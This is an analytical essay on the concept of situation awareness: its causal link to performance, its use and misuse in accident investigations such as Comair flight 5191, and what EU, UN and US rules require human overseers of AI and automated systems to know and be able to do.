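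Suppose experienced drivers average 8 out of 10 on the traffic quiz and handle 90 per cent of merges well, while novices average 5 and handle 70 per cent well. Across the whole group, quiz scores will correlate with good merging. But if the experienced drivers merge better only because they brake earlier and leave larger gaps, a display that raises the novices' average score to 8 will not improve their merging. This example shows why Flach's warning against treating situation awareness as a cause matters in practice.

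Workload can have the same effect, because heavy traffic leaves a driver less time to look around and also makes merging harder. Assigning displays at random doesn't solve this problem, since a display can change several things at once. In *Avatar-based versus conventional vital sign display in a central monitor*, anaesthesia staff monitored several patients on one screen, which showed either numbers and waveforms or animated figures. After ten seconds the screen went dark and the staff recalled the state of two critical patients. With the animated figures they recalled four more vital signs on average (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 6). They also rated their workload 6 points lower on the NASA-TLX (0.5 to 11). If they had then treated patients faster, either the extra knowledge or the lighter workload could have explained it.

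A better test would give one group of drivers a display that shows the van's position, and another group a display that makes driving equally easy but shows nothing about the van. If knowing the van's position helps drivers merge, the first group should merge more safely than the second, while both groups should be about equally good at keeping their distance from the car in front.

### How large a benefit to expect

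Suppose a display raises awareness scores by half a standard deviation, enough to move a typical driver from the 50th to about the 69th percentile. If the 0.26 correlation is entirely causal, and the display affects performance only through awareness, performance should rise by 0.5 × 0.26, or 0.13 of a standard deviation. That would move a typical driver from the 50th to about the 55th percentile in performance. If skill explains half the correlation, the gain falls to 0.065 of a standard deviation.

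Noise in the quiz, by contrast, weakens the observed correlation and so makes the predicted gain too small. If the quiz has a reliability of 0.5, the same display should raise performance by 0.13 ÷ 0.5, or 0.26 of a standard deviation.

Most experiments are too small to detect such gains. An experiment would need about 930 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.13 standard deviations. Having everyone use both displays helps, but an experiment with 24 people would still have only about a one in ten chance, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between people's performance with the two displays. So a small experiment in which a display improved awareness but not performance is very weak evidence against the causal claim. But defenders who explain a null result by saying that the expected benefit was tiny should stop calling awareness critical to performance in that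 task.

### Training that raises awareness

Walshe, Crowley and colleagues (2019), in *Educational Interventions to Enhance Situation Awareness*, reviewed 39 articles on training for health professionals. Only four tested training aimed specifically at situation awareness, while the others covered broader courses that included it. The most common training method was simulation, used in 31 articles.

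Walshe and colleagues pooled the trials and found that simulation-based training produced better awareness scores than other kinds of teaching (effect size 0.61, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 1.06). Extra training in nontechnical skills, such as teamwork, had an estimated effect of 0.54, which was not significant. The abstract gives the confidence interval for this estimate as 0.18 to 1.26, but the lower limit must be missing a minus sign, because an interval centred on 0.54 and ending at 1.26 starts at −0.18.

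This is reasonable evidence that training can raise awareness scores, but it doesn't show that higher awareness improves care, because the pooled outcome was awareness itself. If the effect size is in standard deviations, the same arithmetic as for the display gives a predicted performance gain of about 0.16 standard deviations. Even if a trial found better care after simulation training, awareness might not be the reason, since trainees also practise giving drugs, dividing up the work and staying calm. People who trained in a simulator also have an advantage when researchers test awareness in one, because they know how emergencies unfold there.

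### Twenty-four Army aviators

The US Army experiment that reported higher workload with transparent displays also measured awareness and performance. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, asked 24 aviators to respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a drifting circle on a target and manage fuel, all at the same time on a computer. Automation could take over a task when a computer model estimated that the aviator's workload was too high.

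Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions. Two used a "transparent" display, which showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would act, and two used an "opaque" display, which did not. With each display, the automation took over jobs by itself in one session (a forced handoff) and only suggested doing so in the other (a voluntary handoff). The researchers froze the task at intervals to ask SAGAT questions.

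The table gives averages calculated from the results for the four sessions. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of the task scores so that higher numbers meant more workload. The table restores the original sign, so higher scores are better.

| Measure | Opaque | Transparent | Forced | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
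| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Warning lights | 65 | 67 | 66 | 67 |
| Radio calls | 55 | 59 | 44 | 69 |
| Self-rated workload (NASA-TLX) | 61 | 61 | 62 | 61 |

These numbers contradict the study's summary, which reports that opaque displays gave better projection, multitasking and monitoring of the warning lights. The averages were better with transparent displays on all three. The reversed signs might explain the discrepancy for multitasking and monitoring, but not for projection, which Vogl and colleagues didn't reverse. The published averages might also be wrong. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the Army shouldn't follow the study's advice to use opaque displays by default.

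The reported rise in workload has the same problem, because it is based mainly on the multitasking and warning-light scores. The aviators' own workload ratings barely differed between displays, and their pupil and heart-rhythm measurements did not differ significantly. The study is therefore a poor example of a failed prediction about workload.

Projection and multitasking moved in the same direction, whichever display was better. That fits the causal claim, but Vogl and colleagues didn't test whether better projection accounted for the better multitasking. Some of the questions also make that explanation unlikely. One projection question asked how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, a fact about the experiment that is of little use in flying.

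Voluntary handoffs improved comprehension and radio performance, but here too the better comprehension may not have caused the better performance. One comprehension question asked which jobs had been automated in the previous round. Aviators who made those decisions themselves would remember them better, and they could also avoid giving up the radio in the middle of a call. Perception got worse with voluntary handoffs, so a single awareness score would have hidden the fact that comprehension and perception changed in opposite directions.

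### Knowing more without doing better

*User Perceptions of Different Vital Signs Monitor Modalities During High-Fidelity Simulation* reports a clearer difference between the results for awareness and performance. In this trial, 52 anaesthesia teams handled simulated emergencies with a conventional monitor, an animated patient or a split screen showing both. They were more likely to name the correct cause of the emergency with the animated patient. But performance with the split screen was only "non-inferior" to performance with the conventional monitor, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin the researchers had set in advance.

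One likely reason is that many first steps in an emergency are the same whatever the cause. A team can give oxygen and call for help before it knows why the patient is deteriorating. Knowing the cause may matter more later, when the team must choose between treatments, so a short simulation could end before the benefit appears.

Performance can also improve without any gain in awareness. In Garland and Endsley's proceedings, Vidulich notes that a more accurate missile will increase the number of aircraft a pilot shoots down, regardless of what the pilot knows. In the same volume, John Reising reports that pilots flew curved landing approaches more accurately when a head-up display drew the route as a path in the sky. Several said the display gave them instant situation awareness, but Reising was sceptical because following a drawn path is a largely automatic skill that takes little understanding.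 He reports no separate test of what the pilots knew, so the experiment can't show whether the display improved their awareness.

### Doing well without knowing enough

In a paper for the same conference, Christopher Wickens explains how a display can improve routine flying but leave the pilot less prepared for a surprise. He estimates that pilots spend perhaps 95 to 99 per cent of their flying time keeping to the flight path. They do this best with a forward view that shows the route as a tunnel in the sky, but that view is too narrow to show hazards to the side and behind. A map seen from above is better for keeping track of traffic and high ground, but worse for precise flying.

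If evaluators weighted each kind of performance by the time it occupies, they would choose the tunnel. Wickens thinks awareness of hazards should count for much more than the share of time hazards take up, because mistakes in rare events can be catastrophic. Suppose surprises take up 5 per cent of the time, and mistakes are equally likely at any moment but do 100 times as much harm during a surprise. Surprises would then account for about 84 per cent of the expected harm from mistakes. Wickens adds that test flights tend to hide the problem, since test pilots are highly skilled and usually know that a failure is coming.

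The diagnostic claim is most convincing here. A pilot can follow the tunnel perfectly without knowing there is a mountain beside it, and no measure of how accurately he flies will reveal this. If SAGAT questions show that most pilots don't know about the mountain, the designer can add it to the display before a pilot has to leave the tunnel quickly. The answers also identify what the pilots don't know, which a poor flying score would not.

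When a system is automated, good performance is even weaker evidence of what the operator knows. NASA lecture slides cite a China Airlines crew that failed to monitor engine thrust. In that 1985 incident, an engine on a Boeing 747 lost power, and the autopilot compensated for a while before the aircraft rolled over and dived. The crew regained control, but the steady flight beforehand did not show that they were ready to take over.

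In a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but also reduced awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. Their later paper, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, calls this general pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. ("DOA" is the degree of automation.)

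However, the evidence on awareness was mixed. Of the 11 experiments that measured it, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The meta-analysis also counted some failures to catch the automation's mistakes as lost awareness, so using those results to explain why people miss such mistakes would be circular.

Most participants in the laboratory studies were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the predicted trade-off with expert operators in a full nuclear control room simulator and didn't find it. On their measure, awareness improved with more automation. They had already argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would make laboratory results a poor guide to what happens in a power station.

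Wickens and colleagues reply that the nuclear study wasn't a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, while the automation that guided operators through their procedures kept working, so more of that automation might well have helped. They also object that the awareness measure covered which readings were important, whereas the operators needed to know what the readings were. Both are good objections. Wickens and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the operators' own ratings, which did fit the lumberjack effect, deserved more weight, because self-ratings are a poor guide to what people know. It remains uncertain whether the effect occurs in real control rooms, as Wickens and colleagues accept.

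### What would confirm the diagnostic claim

Defenders who say that awareness matters mainly in emergencies are still predicting that operators who know less during routine work will perform worse when something unexpected happens, even if their routine performance was just as good.

To test this, researchers could measure what operators know while the automation works, then make it fail without warning. They would choose the relevant questions in advance and compare operators whose routine performance was similar. According to NASA's slides, people handle the first failure especially badly because they don't expect it, so each person could be tested on only one failure. If 20 per cent of the well-informed operators and 40 per cent of the others failed to recover, the researchers would need about 160 people for a good chance of detecting the difference. They should also leave some operators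 out of the questioning, in case the questions make people more alert.

The prediction could fail in several ways. Operators might learn all they need from an alarm within seconds, so their earlier ignorance would make no difference. Skilled operators might recover well with little prior knowledge, or small lapses in routine performance might predict trouble as well as the awareness scores do. Defenders of the construct should say beforehand which emergencies they expect awareness to help with.

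Awareness scores could predict performance without helping designers improve it. To test whether they help, researchers could give two design teams the same display to improve. Both teams would get the records of routine performance, but only one would also get the answers to the awareness questions. Each new operator would then use one of the redesigned displays to handle an unexpected failure. If operators recovered equally often with both displays, the awareness scores would not have helped the team that had them.

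## Using the concept in an accident investigation

Accident investigators almost never have awareness scores, because nobody tests a crew's awareness just before a crash. They have wreckage, recordings and interviews, and they know the outcome. They usually arrive at "loss of situation awareness" in three steps. Suppose a driver has hit a van. The investigator first works back from the collision to the facts she needed to know to avoid it: the van was on the ramp, it was closing fast, and a lorry blocked the next lane. He then establishes that she could have known these facts. Finally, he notes that she didn't act on them, and he calls the mismatch between those facts and her behaviour a loss of awareness.

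### Where hindsight comes in

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as having been foreseeable once it is known. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Knowing the ending also changed which facts in the description they thought were relevant.

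Hindsight distorts an investigation most by changing which facts seem relevant. The van is one of three facts on the investigator's list, but for the driver it was one of dozens, including a speed sign, a motorcyclist and a child asking for a drink, and nothing marked it as the one that would matter. Hindsight also affects the second step, because a sign that is easy to find when an investigator looks for it may have been easy to miss at night. Trying hard to be fair probably won't fix this, since Fischhoff's participants couldn't ignore the outcome when he asked them to.

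### Counting lost awareness

Some researchers count these verdicts across many incidents. In 1996 Jones and Endsley classified awareness errors in reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US programme that collects voluntary incident reports from pilots and controllers. They assigned 76 per cent of the errors to perception, about 20 per cent to comprehension and the remaining 4 per cent or so to projection. They found the reports by searching for the phrase "situational awareness", so the sample favours incidents that somebody had already described in those terms.

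The percentages suggest that designers should first make information easier to notice. But a failure of perception is also the easiest kind to spot in a written report, because a pilot can write that he didn't see the warning. A driver who wrongly expects the ramp to be empty may not look at it, and so never see the van. A coder who reads that she never saw it will probably record a failure of perception, although her wrong expectation came first.

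Jentsch, Barnett and colleagues (1999), in *Who is flying this plane anyway?*, analysed more than 300 reports from the same programme. They concluded that lost awareness was responsible for an incident more often when the captain was flying than when the first officer was, and that the pilot flying was more likely to lose awareness than the other pilot. Dekker fairly cites the study as an example of researchers treating lost awareness as a cause, but hindsight alone doesn't easily explain the difference between captains and first officers, because the outcome was known in both groups.

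A more serious problem is that incident reports mostly leave out errors that a colleague caught in time. Suppose captains and first officers each lose track of their altitude on 100 of every 10,000 flights they fly. Captains speak up quickly and catch 80 of the first officers' lapses, but first officers hesitate to correct a superior and catch only 60 of the captains'. That leaves 40 incidents with the captain flying and 20 with the first officer. Captains would seem twice as likely to lose awareness, even though both groups lose it equally often. An airline would do better to train first officers to speak up than to train captains to pay attention.

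Counts can also mislead when they reflect investigators' habits of wording. *The danger of losing situation awareness* cites a figure that 85 per cent of Australian safety investigators' reports in 1996 referred to a loss of situation awareness. That is good evidence that investigators favoured the term, but it doesn't show how often pilots lost track of what was happening.

### Comair flight 5191, with the label

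On 27 August 2006, an hour before sunrise, Comair flight 5191 crashed while taking off from Lexington, Kentucky. According to the FAA's *Bombardier CL-600-2B19*, the controller had directed the crew to runway 22, which was 7,003 feet long. They instead turned onto runway 26, which was 3,501 feet long, about 240 feet too short for the aircraft to reach liftoff speed. The crash killed 49 of the 50 people on board, all but the first officer.

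The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) that the probable cause of a takeoff from the wrong runway was the crew's failure to use the available cues to work out where they were and to check that they were on the right runway. This is more specific than saying that the crew lost situation awareness while taxiing. The board added that the crew's "nonpertinent conversation" had "resulted in a loss of positional awareness", and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) should have required a separate clearance for every runway crossing.

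The NTSB was less certain in its detailed findings, reproduced in the FAA's *LEX Findings* (2022), where it concluded only that the conversation "likely contributed" to the crew's loss of positional awareness. Its accident database lists "became lost/disoriented - inattentive - flightcrew" as a cause, so a researcher who counts causes from the database will find inattention without the word "likely".

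The conversation also doesn't fully explain the mistake. The pilots talked about other airlines' hiring for about 40 seconds while taxiing. By the FAA's timeline, they had gone back to their checklist before the captain stopped at the line in front of runway 26, where they spent about 50 seconds. Distraction may explain why they stopped in the wrong place, but not why they failed to notice once there.

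Dekker says the board combined complacency and lost awareness here "in all their circularity". But none of the board's 28 findings mentions complacency. The cockpit recording also gave the board evidence of distraction, so its reasoning did not rest on the crash alone.

### The same crash without the label

At the gate, the first officer said that they would follow taxiway A and that the taxi to runway 22 was short. Their chart showed taxiway A continuing across the end of runway 26 to runway 22. A week earlier, during construction, the airport had closed that stretch and given the name "A" to another taxiway, which branched off about 70 degrees to the left. The pilots' union, ALPA, told the inquiry that the chart was out of date because the publisher's software had missed a change that arrived after hours on a Friday. The closure was also missing from the crew's flight papers and from the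 recorded airport information they used that morning.

The crew also expected some lights to be out. The first officer had landed there in the early hours of the day before, when part of runway 22's edge lighting wasn't working, and he said at the gate that lights were "out all over the place".

Nelson (2008), in *A STAMP Analysis of the LEX Comair 5191 Accident*, reconstructed what the captain would have seen when he stopped. The view resembled what he would have remembered from runway 22 more than what he would have remembered from runway 26:

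| Where the aircraft stops | Across the runway | Red lights slightly to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Runway 22, before the construction change | Dark | Yes, marking the runway end |
| Runway 26, before the change | Blue taxiway lights | None |
| Runway 26, on the morning of the crash | Dark | Yes, on construction barricades |

The two runways also looked alike from the cockpit. Each had pavement 150 feet wide, met another runway after about 1,500 feet, and rose there so that the far end was out of sight. During the take-off run the first officer said it was "weird with no lights", and the captain agreed. About 15 seconds later they ran out of runway. A dark runway fitted what they already believed about the lights, and the board attributed their failure to reconsider partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to look harder for evidence that supports a belief than for evidence against it.

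Plenty of evidence contradicted that belief. A sign and a painted number identified runway 26, and white lines marked off only half the width of its pavement. The pilots had set a marker on their heading display to 227 degrees for runway 22, but the aircraft was pointing to 266 degrees. The board also listed taxiway lights across runway 26 among the visible cues, so the view may have been less dark than Nelson suggests.

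The FAA says that two crews who left minutes earlier had "no difficulty" finding runway 22. But ALPA quotes the first officer of one of those flights, who told investigators he was briefly confused until he saw the sign for runway 22. A captain with 18,000 hours of experience said that after the change "you had to stop, think about what you were doing". ALPA had an interest in defending the pilots, but the quotations come from the board's own interviews. They suggest that the layout was confusing, but that looking at the signs could clear up the confusion.

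Other wrong-runway cases also suggest that airport layout contributes. An FAA study of such events from 1981 to 2006 found that they were most frequent at four airports with five features in common, including runway ends close together and a short taxi from the terminal. Lexington had three of the five. In 1993 another pilot there realised just in time that he was about to use the wrong runway, and he blamed the weather and the layout, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Comair Report Tells Pilots to Double-Check Runways*. Counting wrong-runway events is sounder than counting losses of awareness, because there is a record of which runway an aircraft used.

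Nelson's account has its own hindsight problem. He had worked on the investigation, Dekker supervised his thesis, and he knew which mistake he was explaining. An investigator who sympathizes with the crew can easily find resemblances between two runways, just as a stern one can easily find signs the crew missed. An experiment could test his explanation by giving pilots the old chart in a simulator set to darkness, freezing the simulation at the line in front of runway 26, and asking which runway was ahead. If hardly anyone said 22, the resemblance would explain little.

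### What the label adds and what it leaves out

The label "lost awareness" is true in this case. Before the crash, the first officer had mentioned runway 22 several times, and the crew had set the heading marker for it. This is good evidence that they believed they were on runway 22, and it makes it very unlikely that they chose the shorter runway deliberately. But the board's fourth finding, that the crew "believed that the airplane was on runway 22", describes their mistake more precisely than "lost awareness" does.

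Someone who reads only that the crew lost awareness can't tell whether to correct the chart, paint larger signs or require pilots to check their heading. It is also unclear which level of awareness failed. Missing the sign was a failure of perception, but mistaking an unlit runway for one with broken lights was a failure of comprehension, so a coder could reasonably put the crash in either of Jones and Endsley's main categories.

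The controller didn't know where the aircraft was either, because after clearing it for take-off he had turned to paperwork that could have waited. The board explained that he expected no trouble with the taxi, gave more attention to his radar duties than to the tower, and was probably tired. It did not say that he had lost awareness, and it did not list his conduct among the causes. Anyone who says the pilots lost awareness should be able to explain why the same description doesn't apply to the controller.

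### Lost awareness as an accusation

Dekker is mainly concerned with what happens to people who are said to have lost awareness. He describes a Canadian case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore criminally negligent in causing an accident that killed two people. He doesn't name the case or say how it ended, so it is hard to judge how much the phrase mattered. The prosecutors' argument is bad regardless, because not knowing something is negligent only if a reasonably careful person in the same position would have known it.

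His second case concerns three British soldiers who died in Afghanistan in 2007 when an American jet bombed them by mistake. The English coroner, who had no power to decide guilt, concluded that the aircrew had lost "situational awareness" and were looking at the wrong village. The claim about the village is specific, and somebody could check it against the crew's recordings. Saying that the crew had lost "situational awareness" adds little except a technical-sounding criticism of them.

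Dekker describes the case with the least evidence in an editorial for HindSight (2016), an air safety magazine. Two US Navy fighters collided over the Pacific in September 2014, and searchers never found one of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan Poloski. Half a year later a vice admiral said that Poloski should have exercised more situational awareness by looking outside instead of relying only on his instruments. The Navy had not recovered either aircraft. Poloski's aunt, a retired trial lawyer, objected that the Navy hadn't released the maintenance records either. Without the wreckage or the pilot, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident about what Poloski knew or where he was looking.

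Employers use the phrase too. After a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo in 2009, the airline told the safety board that the probable cause was the crew's loss of situational awareness and failure to follow procedures, according to AVweb's *Colgan Blames Pilots, ALPA Cites Training*. ALPA blamed the aircraft and the airline's training and procedures. In the Lexington inquiry, though, ALPA had used the concept to defend a crew, arguing that bad charts, signs and notices had undermined the crew's perception, comprehension and projection. Either side can evidently use the concept, which is a reason not to treat it as neutral expert evidence when one side brings it up.

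### Two replies

Endsley replies that the concept directs attention to design. The Lexington investigation gives her some support. The board listed the crew's loss of awareness as a contributing factor, but in the same letter it used "positional awareness" to argue for moving maps in cockpits, automatic wrong-runway alerts and runway numbers painted on taxiways. It cited an FAA-sponsored study in which such markings made pilots more aware of runways.

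The investigation of the 2025 Washington midair collision is a better example, because the investigators treated poor awareness as something to explain. They determined that combining two controllers' jobs into one had increased workload and degraded situational awareness, according to ALPA's *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026). That points to a staffing decision, which managers can change.

But people were fixing designs long before they had the term "situation awareness". *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) describes how the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied in 1942 why B-17 pilots kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. The two switches were identical and next to each other, so he put a small rubber wheel on one and a wedge on the other. Slides from Endsley's company, SA Technologies, also weaken her reply, because a reader could easily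 conclude from their count of accidents caused by lost awareness that the pilots were to blame.

Salmon, Walker and Stanton reply in *Broken components versus broken systems* that systems, not people, lose awareness. On their account, people and equipment hold different pieces of information and pass them to one another in what they call transactions. An investigator should map who or what had which information and find where it failed to get through.

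Salmon, Walker and Stanton use the example of a 2007 collision near Kerang, Australia, in which a truck hit a passenger train at a level crossing, killing 11 people on the train. Official investigators wrote that the driver had not responded to the warning lights in time "for reasons not determined". Prosecutors charged him with culpable driving for failing to keep a proper lookout, and a jury acquitted him. Salmon, Walker and Stanton point out that he had driven the route weekly for seven years without meeting a train, that features at the site hid the train from view, and that nobody had passed on reports of earlier near misses. They conclude that it was the system, not the driver, that lost awareness.

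The facts about the crossing are much more useful than the conclusion that "the system lost awareness". That conclusion can be as uninformative as the original label if the only evidence for it is the collision. The authors respond weakly to the charge of circularity, saying that the system lost awareness because awareness is an emergent property, one that belongs to the whole and not to its parts. This describes their theory without explaining what happened at Kerang. The authorities later installed barriers and brighter lights, which the authors dismiss as an attempt to fix the driver, but a barrier may protect a driver who has stopped expecting trains.

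Their method would trace the news of the closed taxiway at Lexington. According to Nelson, the airport faxed it to Comair, but Comair's process for preparing flight papers left out local notices. The recorded airport information had included the closure on the six previous days but not that morning. Tracing the news shows where it stopped but not that the crew needed it, and the safety board found that they could have reached runway 22 without it. An investigator still has to ask what the two pilots believed and whether the notice would have changed their beliefs.

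### Steps for a fair use of the term

An investigator who wants to use the term fairly could work through these steps:

1. Write down what the operator could see and hear at each moment, including whatever was misleading or irrelevant. Someone who doesn't know the outcome should decide which facts the operator needed.
2. Replace "lost awareness" with a particular belief, and give the evidence for it from before the accident. At Lexington the belief was "this is runway 22", and the evidence includes the heading marker.
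3. Find out why the belief made sense. Dekker argues in HindSight that a gap between what was there to see and what somebody saw should begin an investigation, not end it. The investigator should look at the operator's goals, past experience and instructions, and say so plainly if the reason remains unknown.
4. Compare other people who faced the same cues, using interviews, near misses or a simulator. If many of them went wrong, the layout or the equipment deserves most of the attention. If almost nobody did, the investigator should look more closely at what this operator did differently.
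5. Hold everyone to the same standard. If the pilots "lost awareness", so did a controller who wasn't watching and a manager who never heard about the near misses.
6. Name a change that would have corrected the belief in time, and check that it works. An alert that says "runway 26" as the aircraft approaches the line would have given the Comair crew nearly a minute to reconsider.
7. Keep the question of blame separate. A court needs evidence that competent colleagues would have noticed what the operator missed.

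## What AI oversight rules require the overseer to know

An overseer, a person assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene when it goes wrong, needs both knowledge and power. For example, if a system that ranks job applicants rejects good candidates, the recruiter overseeing it can help them only if she notices and has the power to overrule the system. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), includes both in its definition of human oversight, under which at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

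A situation awareness score can be evidence only about what an overseer knows, and much of what the rules expect an overseer to know is not situation awareness in Endsley's sense.

### The AI Act's new dates

The EU's AI Act applies its oversight duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, such as a recruiter's employer.

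Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring tool from 2027 without these duties ever applying.

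The same amendment weakened a separate duty in Article 4, which had required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Organisations now have to take measures to support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee "any specific level", so an employer can comply without testing what its staff know.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the amended text of the main oversight article. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. They must also supply each system so that overseers can do the things in this table, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The article doesn't name a measure for any of them, so the last two columns show what could reasonably count as evidence.

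| What the overseer must be able to do | Knowledge or power | Awareness score | Performance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits | Knowledge | Little use; a written exam would do | Partial evidence |
| Monitor the system, and detect and address anomalies | Both | Evidence about detection | Good evidence |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Knowledge | Not evidence | Evidence, if it measures over-reliance |
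| Interpret the output correctly | Knowledge | Evidence, where answers can be checked | Good evidence |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Power | Not evidence | Good evidence |
| Intervene or stop the system | Power | Not evidence | Good evidence |

The recruiter might need to know, for example, that the system is less accurate on CVs with long career breaks. This limitation doesn't change from day to day, so knowing about it is not situation awareness by Endsley's definition.

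The monitoring requirement is much closer to situation awareness. An examiner could pause a recruiter's simulated working day, hide the screen and ask what share of applicants the system has rejected since lunch, whether that is unusual and where the rate is heading. These questions cover Endsley's three levels, and the examiner can check the answers. But the clause also covers dealing with anomalies, and correct answers can't show that the recruiter would act on an anomaly.

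Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on automated output. Here the overseer has to remain aware of a general fact about people, herself included, and not of the state of the system. She could answer every question about automation bias correctly and still approve whatever the system recommends. Similarly, people who know that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equally long still see one as longer. To find out whether she relies on the system too much, an examiner would have to see what she does when it is wrong.

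Correct interpretation is difficult to test when there is no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system whose provider treats a selection as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women for interview, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the threshold. Whether the selection was unfair is much less clear, and the employer may reasonably disagree with the provider. With groups this small, women would miss the threshold in about 36 per cent of rounds even if every applicant had the same 35 per cent chance of an interview. An awareness test could therefore check whether the recruiter knows the rates, but not whether they have correctly judged the selection's fairness, which matters most to the applicants.

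The last two rows describe powers the overseer must have. An inspector can check that the stop button works and that the system halts safely without assessing anyone's knowledge, but whether the recruiter presses the button in time will still depend on what she knows.

Article 14 is most specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum work. If two reviewers would each accept 20 per cent of false matches, and they judged independently, both would accept only 4 per cent. If both were swayed by the same match score, the figure could be close to 20 per cent. A record of two approvals doesn't show whether the reviewers judged independently.

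### The people assigned

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system themselves and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

A performance test would be the best evidence of competence, and an awareness score could add to it where the job depends on tracking something that changes. Training records don't show whether the training worked. To assess authority, an inspector could check the recruiter's written powers and what happened the last few times she used them, because an override button is of little use if her manager punishes her for pressing it.

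Support depends largely on time and staffing. If the recruiter must review 300 applications in seven and a half hours, she has 90 seconds for each. A high situation awareness score from a quiet test room would not show that she can do the job at that pace.

### How anyone would prove compliance

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle requirements like these. Laux and Ruschemeier find the duty about automation bias especially awkward to test because awareness is an internal state. People also make mistakes for other reasons, so a single bad decision rarely proves bias. Re-running the oversight process as an experiment would be expensive. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could review what the overseers had been told and how quickly they made their decisions. If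 the recruiter approved a ten-page application in three seconds, she almost certainly didn't read it, but the time stamp doesn't show whether she was careless or overloaded.

A provider might also argue that it has "enabled" awareness by putting a warning about automation bias in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so somebody has to check whether the warning had any effect. Their reading is better, but courts can't settle the question until the duties apply.

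EU data protection law comes closer to judging reliance directly. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's top court asked whether a lender's decision had depended decisively on an automated score, even though the lender was formally free to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a company could meet both of the AI Act's oversight duties and its decision could still count as automated under that test.

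Official guidance is incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk. The amended Act also calls for guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), has published practical advice on oversight for use until the EU's technical standards are ready.

The relevant draft standard is prEN 18229-3, which the German standards body DIN published in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The public could comment on it until 7 October. If the EU adopts a final version as a harmonised standard, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the law it covers. The draft sensibly has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, since an overseer can know about the bias and still show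 it. Other clauses cover reaction time, overload and cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. If a system acts within milliseconds, awareness will not help the overseer stop it.

### UN Regulation 157: signs of a driver who can take over

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways while the driver does something else. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. The driver doesn't have to watch the road, but she has to be able to take over, and the car has to check that she can. In the 2023 text, the check works roughly as follows:

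1. The car looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. Unless at least two of them have shown within the last 30 seconds that she is available, it warns her.
2. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car asks her to take over. It also asks if she unfastens her belt or leaves her seat for more than a second.
3. If she doesn't respond, the car starts a manoeuvre to bring itself safely to a stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after asking.

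If she responds by taking hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that she is attentive before it hands over control, for example by checking that she is looking mainly at the road.

Unlike Article 14, the regulation specifies what to measure, but none of its measures is an awareness score. A driver can blink, move her head and look straight at an entry ramp without noticing the van on it. Simulated handovers could test whether drivers notice the van in the time they have, by questioning them afterward, and whether they avoid it, but the regulation doesn't require either test. Its approval tests check how the car responds when the driver is unavailable, but they don't measure how well drivers take over.

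A similar check on the recruiter would confirm that she was at her desk and scrolling, so she could pass it all day while approving every recommendation.

### Directive 3000.09: judgment over the use of force

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, as reissued in January 2023, requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or name a measure of judgment. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that human judgment need not mean manual control of the weapon.

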